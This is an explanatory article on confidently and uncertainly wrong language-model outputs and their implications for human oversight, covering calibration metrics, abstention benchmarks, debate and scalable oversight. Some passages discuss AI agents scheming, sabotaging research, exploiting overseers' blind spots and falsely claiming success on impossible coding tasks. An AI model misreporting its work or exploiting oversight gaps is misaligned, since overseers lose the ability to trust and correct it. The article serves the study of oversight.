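# Confidently wrong and uncertainly wrong AI outputs, and what each means for human oversight

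## What makes an AI output confidently or uncertainly wrong?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, which researchers often call hallucinations. Some are stated with complete assurance and recur whenever the question is asked. Others appear on one attempt but not the next, or come with a warning. Human oversight depends on people deciding which outputs to accept, so it matters which kind of error they are more likely to miss. This question is hard to answer because people use "confident" to mean at least three things: how sure an output sounds, how much probability the model assigns to it, and how consistently the model repeats it.

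### Three meanings of "confident"

Stated confidence is the level of certainty expressed in a model's output, either in words ("definitely", "I think") or as a percentage. Most users never see any other sign of the model's confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) notes that people and automated agents usually receive only the generated text, without the probabilities behind it.

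Those probabilities are the second meaning. A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. For an answer of *T* tokens:

$$P(\text{answer}) = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_T$$

Here *q*₁ is the probability of the first token given the question, *q*₂ that of the second given the question and the first token, and so on. Longer answers tend to have smaller products, so researchers often take the *T*-th root to correct for length. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.65, or 0.87 after this correction. The text before the answer affects its probability even more. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five open models fixed and measured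 their length-corrected probabilities in several contexts. The average was 0.15 after the question alone and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answers. Anyone who reports a model's probability for an answer therefore needs to say how they measured it.

Stability, finally, is whether the same answer comes back when somebody repeats or rephrases the question. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, measure it by collecting *k* further answers and counting the number *c* that contradict the original one:

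$$\text{stability} = 1 - \frac{c}{k}$$

Three contradictions in ten attempts give a score of 0.7.

The more probable an answer is, the more consistently a chatbot tends to give it. Chatbots normally pick each token partly at random, according to the model's probabilities, so an answer with a probability of 0.6 should come up in roughly six attempts out of ten. But a setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the model always takes the most probable token, so even a weakly favoured answer repeats every time. Rewording the question changes the probabilities, so an answer that stays the same over many repeats can still change when the question is paraphrased.

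A stable error is a wrong answer that the model repeats when asked the same question again or a rephrased version of it. A noisy error is a wrong answer that appears on some attempts and not on others. The two labels are best read as ends of a scale, and the border between them depends on how thoroughly one tests. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) counts an error as self-consistent only if fifteen random samples all mean the same as the model's default answer. This rule is strict, since a wrong answer that comes up 95% of the time would pass it less than half the time. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) instead uses 30 paraphrases of each question and crosses them with different instructions and sampling settings.

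The three meanings of confidence can differ widely in practice. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared them on the same items and found that stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than the token probabilities. Yona and colleagues describe a scale for how well the firmness of an answer's wording matches how often the model would repeat that answer. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

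In February 2026 a question spread on social media: "The car wash is 50 metres away. Should I walk or drive?" Chatbots recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on six phrasings of the question with a distance of 100 metres. Six of the seven favoured walking on every phrasing. On average, each of the six made "walk" between nine and about a million times as probable as "drive". The replies can also sound sure. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one that calls walking "definitely faster and more convenient".

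In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. An unhedged date after that instruction implies that the model knows the answer, yet it gave a different date each time.

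These cases fill the top row of the table below. The examples in the bottom row are invented.

| | Stable | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| **Sounds sure** | "Walk" to the car wash, on every phrasing | Three flat, different wrong dates for one birthday |
| **Sounds unsure** | "I think it's Sydney, but please check", every time somebody asks for the capital of Australia | "Possibly five", then "six, I think", for a museum that closes at six |

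A reader of the Sydney answer has a warning in front of them, and asking again will add nothing to it. With the birthday it is the other way round: the wording gives no hint of trouble, while a second attempt gives the game away. A confident error is a wrong answer with high stated confidence or high probability, so it covers the whole top row and may be stable or noisy. (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, sort hallucinations by certainty and by whether the model has the right knowledge.)

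### Measuring confidence: calibration, ECE and AUROC

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence, and on half of those it gives at 50%. The usual measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts *N* answers into *M* bands by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by the number of answers in it:

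$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 48 right, and gives 40 answers at 60% confidence and gets 24 right. Accuracy in the 90% band is 80%, ten points below the confidence, while the 60% band has no gap. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its band's share of the answers, so it is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6 points. The result depends somewhat on where the analyst draws the bands, a choice that papers rarely justify, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain.

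Calibration describes groups of answers, but an overseer reviewing a single answer wants to know whether it is more likely to be wrong than others. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with a tie counting as half a win. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model in the example above scores 0.62.

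If a model gives every answer 95% confidence but is right 80% of the time, all its answers fall into one band, where confidence exceeds accuracy by 15 points. That gap is its ECE. Its AUROC is 0.5, because right and wrong answers get the same confidence. If its developers trained it to give 80% instead, its ECE would drop to zero and it would be perfectly calibrated. But its AUROC would stay at 0.5, and its confidence still wouldn't help users tell which answers were wrong.

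Researchers disagree about whether ECE or AUROC deserves more weight. Yona and colleagues want hallucination evaluations to move away from ECE because averaging hides this weakness, but they also find that a single AUROC figure hides how many good answers a user must discard to avoid the bad ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment because it doesn't measure whether confidence matches accuracy, so a model that inflates all its confidences by the same amount keeps its AUROC. This objection is fair when someone has to act on the number, such as by weighing a 70% chance against the consequences of being wrong. For catching particular errors, AUROC seems more relevant because it measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

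Either measure can take any confidence signal as its input, so a reported score means little unless the reader knows which signal was used. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), for instance, compares stated confidence with agreement among repeated samples. It uses AUROC because agreement comes in coarse steps and the percentages models state are often poorly scaled.

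### Two models with the same accuracy

Scores from a single pass can fail to show how stable a model's errors are. Imagine two models, A and B, that each answer 100 two-choice questions with 95% confidence in every answer. Model A always fails the same 20 questions. Model B has a 20% chance of failing any question on any attempt. On one pass, both get about 80 right, with an ECE of about 15 points and an AUROC of 0.5, so these scores can't distinguish them.

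Ask every question five times and keep the majority answer, and they separate at once. Model A still has 20 errors. Model B now fails a question only when at least three of the five attempts go wrong, which has a probability of

$$10(0.2)^3(0.8)^2 + 5(0.2)^4(0.8) + (0.2)^5 \approx 0.058$$

or about 6 errors in 100. Fifteen attempts would leave Model B with fewer than one error on average, and Model A with 20.

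Repeating each question also helps warn of wrong answers. Model B's five attempts disagree on about 67 of the 100 questions, and the size of the majority predicts well whether the majority answer is right, with an AUROC of about 0.85. Model A's attempts never disagree, so the same signal has an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

This arithmetic slightly overstates the benefit of repetition because it assumes that attempts are independent and that the right answer is the more likely one. If a model gets a two-answer question wrong 60% of the time, taking the majority of five attempts raises the error rate to 68%. When wrong answers vary, as with the birthday, there may be no majority, but the disagreement still gives the user a reason to look the date up.

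Statisticians have an older vocabulary for the contrast. Score each attempt 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, so that the target is 0. The average squared error on a question then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the target, and it stays the same across attempts. Variance is the spread of individual attempts around that average. Model A has a bias of 1 on its 20 bad questions and no variance anywhere, so its squared bias averages 0.20 over the whole list. Model B has an average result of 0.2 on every question, so its squared bias is 0.04 and its variance is 0.16. Squared bias and variance add up to 0.20 for both models. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applies a decomposition of this kind to language models.

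### The overseer, and the overseer's own mistakes

The overseer is the person or trusted system that decides whether to accept an AI output, such as a doctor reviewing a draft diagnosis or a program that screens code before it goes live. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies the difficult case in which the output is an argument that the user could not have produced.

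An overseer who cannot check everything can spot-check, which means examining a sample of outputs closely and using the result to judge or correct the rest. An overseer can also spot-check part of a single output. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a conference organizer tests one of a schedule's *J* requirements at random. A schedule with a conflict fails this test with a probability of at least 1/*J*, however the model behaves.

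Scalable oversight covers methods meant to help an overseer judge work that is too hard or too plentiful to check unaided. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes the problem as supervising systems more intelligent than humans. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) describe it as a training problem in which developers need a reliable signal of which answers to reward, but human supervision is scarce or less capable than the model.

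One such method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue against each other before a judge, who may know much less than either, in the hope that each will expose the other's flaws. In another format, used by Elasky and colleagues, one system proposes a solution and a critic decides whether to agree or object.

The usual comparison is consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer before the judge, without an opponent. Some experiments assign the consultant a wrong answer half the time. This can make consultancy look weaker than it is, so Elasky and colleagues let the consultant defend its own answer.

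Judges' errors, like models' errors, can be stable or noisy. Language models that act as judges tend to favour answers because of their position or length, or because the judge wrote them itself, and this kind of error recurs from case to case. A tired reviewer who misses a slip on Friday but would have caught it on Monday makes a noisy error. Judges' errors are easy to confuse with those of the model under review. A model can repeat the same false claim all week while its reviewer catches it only on some days, or it can make an error only some of the time while its reviewer shares the misconception and approves the error whenever it appears. Asking the model again tests only the model, so testing the judge requires showing the same output to that judge again or to a different one.

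Whether a judge catches a model's mistakes then depends on their error correlation, the degree to which two models or judges go wrong on the same items and in the same way. Suppose Model A gets 20 of 100 answers wrong, and a judge misjudges 20 of the 100. If the judge's mistakes are independent of the model's, the judge accepts about 4 of the 20 wrong answers. If both make their mistakes on the same 20 questions, the judge accepts all 20 wrong answers and notices nothing wrong. Revealing this overlap requires ground-truth feedback, meaning later information about whether an answer was right.

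## Why might one kind of error be worse for oversight?

Overseers have limited time, and a check that catches one kind of error may miss the other. In the earlier example, repeating each question five times removed most of Model B's errors but none of Model A's 20. Researchers have drawn at least four conclusions about which kind is more worrying. They rarely argue with one another directly, and some hold more than one of these views.

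### Stable errors get past the checks

Most checks on AI outputs rely on some sign of error, such as a hedge, conflicting answers, or a reviewer's objection. When an AI consistently gives the same wrong answer in confident wording, the first two signs are missing. If the reviewers share the misconception behind the error, they won't object either.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes the most developed case of this kind. It examines a plan to hand alignment research over to AI agents. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.) Each generation of agents would help vet the next, and the work would end in an "overall safety assessment", which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective).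 The paper argues that even if the agents do not sabotage the research, this assessment could look convincing and be catastrophically wrong.

The argument starts from the premise that some AI safety research has no clear criteria for success and that human judgement of it is systematically flawed. Researchers can't safely release a possibly dangerous system to see whether it does harm, so they use substitutes such as honesty tests and then have to judge how much the results mean. An agent that learns from flawed judgements will make the same mistakes, and reviewers with the same flaws will approve them.

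An assessment can also go wrong even when every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence against scheming but all depend on the same assumption about how agents behave. In an invented example, an assessor starts at even odds, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the agent is not scheming. Ten independent papers would lower the probability of scheming to about 0.1%, but if the ten amount to one piece of evidence, it would fall only to 33%.

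Human research has these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors would be harder to spot in AI research:

- Training rewards agents for work that people approve, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that reviewers miss.
- Agents make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers may not think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so tip off the model under test.
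- Agents share training data, training methods and weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so their mistakes are more correlated than those of human researchers.
- Agents produce more research, so an assessment may draw on a much larger body of evidence, with connections that are harder to trace.
- Solutions may depend on arguments that people cannot follow.

In most fields, later work exposes mistaken assessments, but in AI oversight an over-optimistic assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

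Some of the five reasons are not about stability: a noisy error would be just as hard to find in a huge volume of research or in an argument nobody can follow. The case is weakest where it moves from present errors to future ones. Bowkis and colleagues report that GPT-5.5, given impossible coding tasks, falsely claimed success in 29% of samples, but they grant that many current errors of this sort are relatively easy to catch. The figure also doesn't show whether the same tasks prompt the false claim every time.

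Training will plausibly push errors into reviewers' blind spots, though this is a forecast. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) compares the model to a student who learns which wrong answers a less intelligent teacher will mark as right. Anthropic's researchers consider systematic errors that a model can learn to exploit the most challenging case for scalable oversight.

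### Noisy errors do harm before anyone can average them out

Hägele and colleagues argue that variance usually builds up over a chain of actions unless something corrects it. Averaging several attempts is one possible correction. This is easy when the output is an answer, because a person can ask again and keep the majority answer. It is impractical when an agent takes actions that nobody can undo between attempts, such as deleting a customer's records.

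Hägele and colleagues found that variance made up a larger share of models' errors the longer the models reasoned and acted. They therefore expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but starts reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

Small risks add up over long tasks. If an agent has a 1% chance of slipping at each step, it will slip at least once in 63% of tasks with 100 steps. A much rarer failure may never appear in testing, and an average score can hide it even when it does. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1%. For this reason, the paper leaves safety out of its overall reliability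 score and treats any decline in safety separately.

Critics have mainly questioned whether a model is less dangerous when variance makes up more of its error. In the blog post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error is variance, but RobertM sees no reason to conclude that it won't coherently pursue harmful goals. In replies to the post, the Hot Mess team conceded that they had overstated some implications. One of them still thought such a model would be much safer, because any unintended goal would differ between copies of the model and over time.

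There is also a gap in the argument about accumulation, because bias accumulates as well. Suppose each of *n* steps adds the same fixed error *b* and an independent random error with variance σ². The expected squared error at the end is

$$(nb)^2 + n\sigma^2$$

The fixed part grows with the square of *n*, so in this simple model the share of error due to variance falls as tasks get longer. For that share to rise, something else has to happen. For example, one slip might lead to others, as when an agent misreads a file and bases all its later work on the misreading. Hägele and colleagues did not investigate the mechanism.

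They also worry about the bias that comes from training a model on the wrong objective. As models improve, variance should shrink, and so should the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective. But if developers chose the wrong objective, a better model will pursue it more faithfully, and that error would come to dominate. So although the paper is often read as a warning about noise, it recommends more research on badly chosen training goals, which would produce stable errors.

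### Stable errors are easier to fix

Programmers generally prefer a bug that appears every time to one that comes and goes, because they can reproduce it, look for the cause and check whether a change fixed it. Users benefit from this consistency too. Once they know which 20 questions Model A fails, they can send those to a person and rely on the model for the other 80, but they can't do this with Model B because it has no fixed set of questions that it fails.

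Rabanser and colleagues take a related view from aviation and nuclear engineering, where designers model failures in advance. They would rather have a system that fails in expected ways than one whose failures are rare but unpredictable. They don't claim that stable errors are easier to repair, but one of their measures gives such errors full marks. It takes an agent's success rate *p* on each task over repeated runs and averages this score across tasks:

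$$\text{consistency} = (2p - 1)^2$$

An agent that always fails a task scores 1 on it, the same as one that always succeeds. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. Over many runs, Model A would score 1 and Model B would score 0.36, although both are right 80% of the time.

Some evidence suggests that systematic work can reduce known failures. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that AI agents reduced ten problems in small models, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). But researchers had already identified these problems and had ways to measure them. The paper cautions that its results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that the fixes may have harmed abilities that weren't measured. It also did not test whether the gains would last through extensive further training, so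 developers might have to fix the same error more than once.

The larger difficulty is noticing the error, because nobody can repair it until someone does. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves. They abandoned it only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. The correction lasted, which fits the optimistic view of stable errors, but it depended on an experiment that could prove the physicists wrong. Without ground-truth feedback, a stable error may continue.

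Noise isn't always harder to handle, either. Where people can repeat an attempt, averaging the results reduces noise even if nobody understands its cause. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a reply to Hägele and colleagues, argues that their measure of inconsistency combines at least three problems with different causes and fixes. If so, some noisy errors may be as fixable as stable ones.

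### Shared mistakes and the cost of one failure

"Walk" to the car wash is about as stable as an error can be, and most people would catch it at once. A noisy error can still get past a reviewer who shares it. On a fourth view, then, stability matters less than whether the overseer shares the error and how much a single failure costs. A rough formula shows why:

$$\text{expected harm} = N \times e \times m \times L$$

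Here *N* is the number of outputs, *e* the share that are wrong, *m* the share of wrong outputs that the overseer accepts, and *L* the average loss from each accepted error. Stability is not in the formula, so it can matter only by changing one of these quantities.

When a human judges a debate between AI models, whether the judge's errors are random or systematic may matter more than whether the models' errors are. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) treats the judge as a source of answers that vary somewhat from one occasion to the next. Asking the same question more often can deal with this variation, but if the judge is systematically wrong about a question, the only remedy is to ask different questions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) likewise expects a judge's random errors to "wash out" during training,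 and treats only systematic ones as a concern.

*Low stakes alignment*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021), distinguishes settings by the harm a failure causes, *L*. It defines a setting as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care instead about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. If the system starts to behave badly, its developers can retrain it before anything irreversible happens.

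Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, and let *k* be the delay, counted in decisions, before the system can learn from one. The most damage it can do before retraining is then about ρ*k*. Over *T* decisions, the aim is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a system that has the right goals, to the order of

$$\rho k \sqrt{T}$$

Because √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, the allowed shortfall per decision shrinks over time. If ρ is $10 and *k* is 100, it is $1 per decision after a million decisions and 10 cents after a hundred million, ignoring constants. The guarantee means little if ρ*k* is large compared with everything at stake.

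In a high-stakes setting, a few bad decisions can do unacceptable damage before anyone can retrain the system. Good average behaviour is not enough, because either a stable error or a noisy one can be disastrous the first time it occurs. In a low-stakes setting, people can tolerate some of either, and retraining should gradually remove the stable ones. Retraining works only if the overseer recognises them as errors, so Christiano's distinction between high and low stakes doesn't remove the problem of mistakes that the overseer shares with the system. He also warns that even if every decision is low-stakes, things could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people cannot understand.

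The weakest part of the fourth view is that it treats stability as separate from the other quantities. Buhl and colleagues describe an AI research agent that works in a sealed datacentre, which its developers reset after each run. They argue that sabotaging a research paper would take a certain number of bad actions, and that an agent with a low error rate is unlikely to take that many in one run.

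How stable an agent's errors are can greatly change the risk of sabotage, even when the error rate stays the same. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions per run, 1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage requires ten bad actions in one run. If the bad actions are independent, the chance of ten or more in a run is less than one in ten million. Now suppose instead that the agent is wrong about only one topic, but always wrong about it, and that the topic comes up in one run out of a hundred and makes every action in that run bad. The average error rate is still 1%, but the chance of ten or more bad actions in a run is one in a hundred.

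### Where the four views part

Much of the disagreement depends on facts that researchers can investigate:

- How many wrong answers survive repetition and rephrasing? If few do, simple checks will catch most errors, and the case against stable errors loses much of its force.
- Do people accept stable errors more often than noisy ones? Someone who reads an answer only once cannot see whether it is stable, so the way it sounds may matter more.
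- Does noise make up more of the error as models improve and tasks get longer, and does the total harm grow with it?
- Once somebody finds a stable error, do users learn to avoid it, and do developers' fixes last?
- How far do models' mistakes overlap with those of their overseers, and does training on human approval increase the overlap?
- How much important work can people arrange so that no single failure is very costly?

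## How often are language models wrong while sure?

Early studies of calibration were encouraging. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, and could estimate with some success whether an answer they had just written was true. Most of this work used models fresh from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. Chatbots are then trained further, partly on human preferences. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) measured calibration on a set of exam questions before and after this further training, and the expected calibration error rose from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points.

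Both studies relied on token probabilities, which few users see. Newer benchmarks measure behaviour instead. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, tests stated confidence by asking for a percentage with each answer. When it appeared in early 2025, leading models got fewer than one question in ten right, with calibration errors above 70 percentage points. The questions were selected because models failed them, so these errors would be smaller on ordinary questions.

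### Answering when told to abstain

Another approach is to let the model decline and see whether it does. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 short factual questions to models, on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models had no search tools, and the instructions told them to answer only if confident, because abstaining was better than being wrong. Any answer therefore implies confidence, however it is worded. A second model graded each response as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. With *c* right answers and *i* wrong ones out of *N* questions, the main score is

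$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{c - i}{N}$$

The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. A rate of 80% means that when the model did not have the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining, not that 80% of all its answers were wrong.

In November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, so it got about half of all the questions wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, after getting 36% of the questions right and about 31% wrong. The much smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so a model with low accuracy can evidently still be fairly good at declining to answer.

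Scores have since risen a great deal. In October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis revised its benchmark as *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dropping questions that had become too easy. At the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but scored 46, which implies that it got about 22% wrong. Leaving partly right answers aside, roughly one in 14 of Carbon's answers was wrong, compared with one in four of Fable's.

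Some of that difference comes from how readily each model answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Fable 5, on the older question set. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, and the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. As shares of all questions, right and wrong answers each rose by 1.8 percentage points, so the two models' scores were level. Anthropic reports a similar change in Claude Mythos 5.1, which abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers.

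These figures come from a single pass, so they don't directly reveal whether the errors are stable. But Jackson and colleagues also ran the test ten times on a sample of models, and each model's score had a standard deviation below 0.005. Take a model that gets 40% right and 40% wrong. If chance decided every question afresh on each pass, the standard deviation on a scale from −1 to 1 would be

$$\sqrt{0.8 / 6000} \approx 0.012$$

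or more than twice what they observed. Most questions must therefore have come out the same way each time, unless the models ran at a temperature so low that they could hardly vary. A question can still come out wrong every time with a different wrong answer, as the three birthdays did.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues, who ran the birthday test, blame models' readiness to guess partly on how benchmarks are scored. Most give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Developers who tune and choose models by such scores will end up with models that guess.

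Now suppose that a wrong answer costs *t*/(1−*t*) points, where *t* is a number between 0 and 1. The average gain from answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p - t}{1 - t}$$

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. At 70% it loses 0.2 points, and at 75% answering and abstaining come out equal. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to state the threshold in the instructions, so that a tester can change it and check whether the model answers more or fewer questions accordingly.

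*AA-Omniscience* subtracts 1 point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. Fable 5.1 gave more right answers than Fable 5 but also equally many more wrong ones, so the two models score the same at that threshold. With a penalty of 3 points, Fable 5 would have scored about −1 on the older questions and Fable 5.1 about −4. On the newer set, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. This rescoring is a little unfair because nobody told the models about the larger penalty, but a hospital or a law firm might well set the penalty at 3 or higher.

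Incentives have started to change. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes that Artificial Analysis's main index, which ranks models on general ability, now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this benchmark and 5% to avoiding hallucinations. By a rough calculation, if a model gets 60% of the questions right and answers half of the rest wrongly, one more guess would raise its index score only if the guess had more than about a 78% chance of being right.

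Scoring rules can discourage a model from answering when its confidence is low, but they don't prevent wrong answers to which the model assigns a probability close to 1, because that probability exceeds almost any threshold for answering.

### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

Such errors would be easy to explain if they all came from false information in the training data. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for a stranger kind, in which the model normally gives the right answer. They used small open models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families and two standard sets of general-knowledge questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The procedure had three steps:

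1. Find questions that the model answers correctly six times out of six, once by always taking the most probable token and five times with random sampling.
2. Ask each question again after some new introductory text. In one version, the user mentions a big school project and asks for help with the tricky parts. Another describes two students, Alice and Bob, who only need to pass a test, and contains deliberate spelling mistakes.
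3. Keep the questions that the model now gets wrong, and measure how certain it is of each wrong answer.

Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the runner-up's, and semantic entropy, which reflects how much the meaning varies across repeated answers. For each model, they set the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were on the certain side of the cut-off. The version of Mistral trained to follow instructions named Scholastic when asked plainly who published *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*. When the question followed the text about the school project, it instead named the author, J.K. Rowling, with a first-token probability of 0.99.

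Instruction training made the Mistral model more confident in its wrong answers, in line with the GPT-4 result. The original model gave about a fifth of its wrong answers a probability of at least 0.5, while the instruction-trained version gave about a fifth of its wrong answers a probability of at least 0.9.

In their follow-up, *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues name each combination of knowledge and certainty:

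| | Certain of the wrong answer | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows the right answer** | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| **Does not know it** | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

The researchers tested whether the rows differ in substance by trying to correct the errors with "steering", which shifts a model's internal activity towards the pattern seen with true answers. Steering adds no outside facts, so it should work only if the model already has the knowledge. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13–21% of the errors on questions whose answers the models knew and 5–7% of the errors on the other questions. The difference supports the classification, although steering failed to correct most of the errors even in the top row.

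*HACK* also replaced the school project and the two students with 56 more natural prompts, including plain requests for accurate answers. The models still made errors with certainty. This table gives the share of errors on known questions that counted as certain, for four models and two of the measures:

| Model | First-token probability: TriviaQA | First-token probability: Natural Questions | Semantic entropy: TriviaQA | Semantic entropy: Natural Questions |
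|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 17.6% | 39.6% | 11.2% | 20.0% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 22.4% | 28.7% | 22.8% | 31.2% |
| Llama-Instruct | 27.4% | 30.1% | 14.9% | 19.7% |
| Gemma-Instruct | 24.8% | 28.7% | 20.7% | 24.0% |

The rows are hard to compare because each model has its own cut-off. That is how Mistral-Instruct can have a smaller share than Mistral in one column even though its errors have higher probabilities. The percentages are also shares of errors, and errors were uncommon. With natural prompts, Mistral wrongly answered about 5% of the TriviaQA questions it knew and 9% of the Natural Questions ones. Errors of this type that it made with certainty therefore affected very roughly 1% and 4% of those questions.

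Even these rates may be too high, because some of the "errors" look right. In one published example, Gemma-Instruct names Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*. The expected answer was June Lockhart, from the 1960s series, but Parker plays the part in the 2018 remake. In another, Gemma answers "species richness" when asked for the measure of the number of species in an area. That is the standard term, but the answer key has "biodiversity". Simhi and colleagues checked forty errors by hand for *HACK* and judged only one to be essentially correct, so mislabelling may be rare overall. But it is probably more common among the errors made with certainty, because a model is more likely to be certain when its answer is right.

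To test whether high-certainty errors depend on the prompt, Simhi and colleagues compared those each model made after the school-project text with those it made after the text about Alice and Bob. For Mistral-Instruct on TriviaQA, 36% of the combined list appeared under both prompts, compared with 8% for randomly chosen errors and 14% for the errors in which the model was least certain. High-certainty errors were therefore more likely to recur, but nearly two-thirds of them still appeared under only one prompt.

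By design, the model also answers every one of these questions correctly when asked plainly. Rewording the prompt can often remove these confident errors, even when repeating the same prompt would produce the same wrong answer. They are less persistent than the "walk" answer to the car wash question, which appeared under every phrasing.

The stubborn errors are more likely to be in the bottom row, among questions the model cannot answer at all. Small models have many such questions. Llama-3.1-8B failed all six attempts on 31% of questions in TriviaQA and 64% in Natural Questions, and had a mixture of right and wrong attempts on only 3–5%. *HACK* measures certainty mainly in the top row, so it doesn't show how many of these failures were uninformed guesses and how many came with doubt.

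Larger models should have fewer knowledge gaps, which makes the top row more important for them. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion weights. It measured the probability of each possible answer at the moment the model committed to one, counting different wordings of the same answer together. In 16–47% of the instruction-trained models' hallucinations, the right answer already had substantial probability, and this share rose steadily with model size.

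A model can favour the right answer and still give a wrong one, partly because it divides the right answer's probability among several wordings. As an invented example, suppose "New York", "NYC" and "Manhattan" would all count as correct and have probabilities of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, while "Boston" has 0.40. The right answer has 0.60 in total, but a model that picks the most probable wording outputs "Boston". *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* found that failures differed from comparable correct answers in how the right answer's probability was distributed over its wordings. This pattern was absent in models without instruction training.

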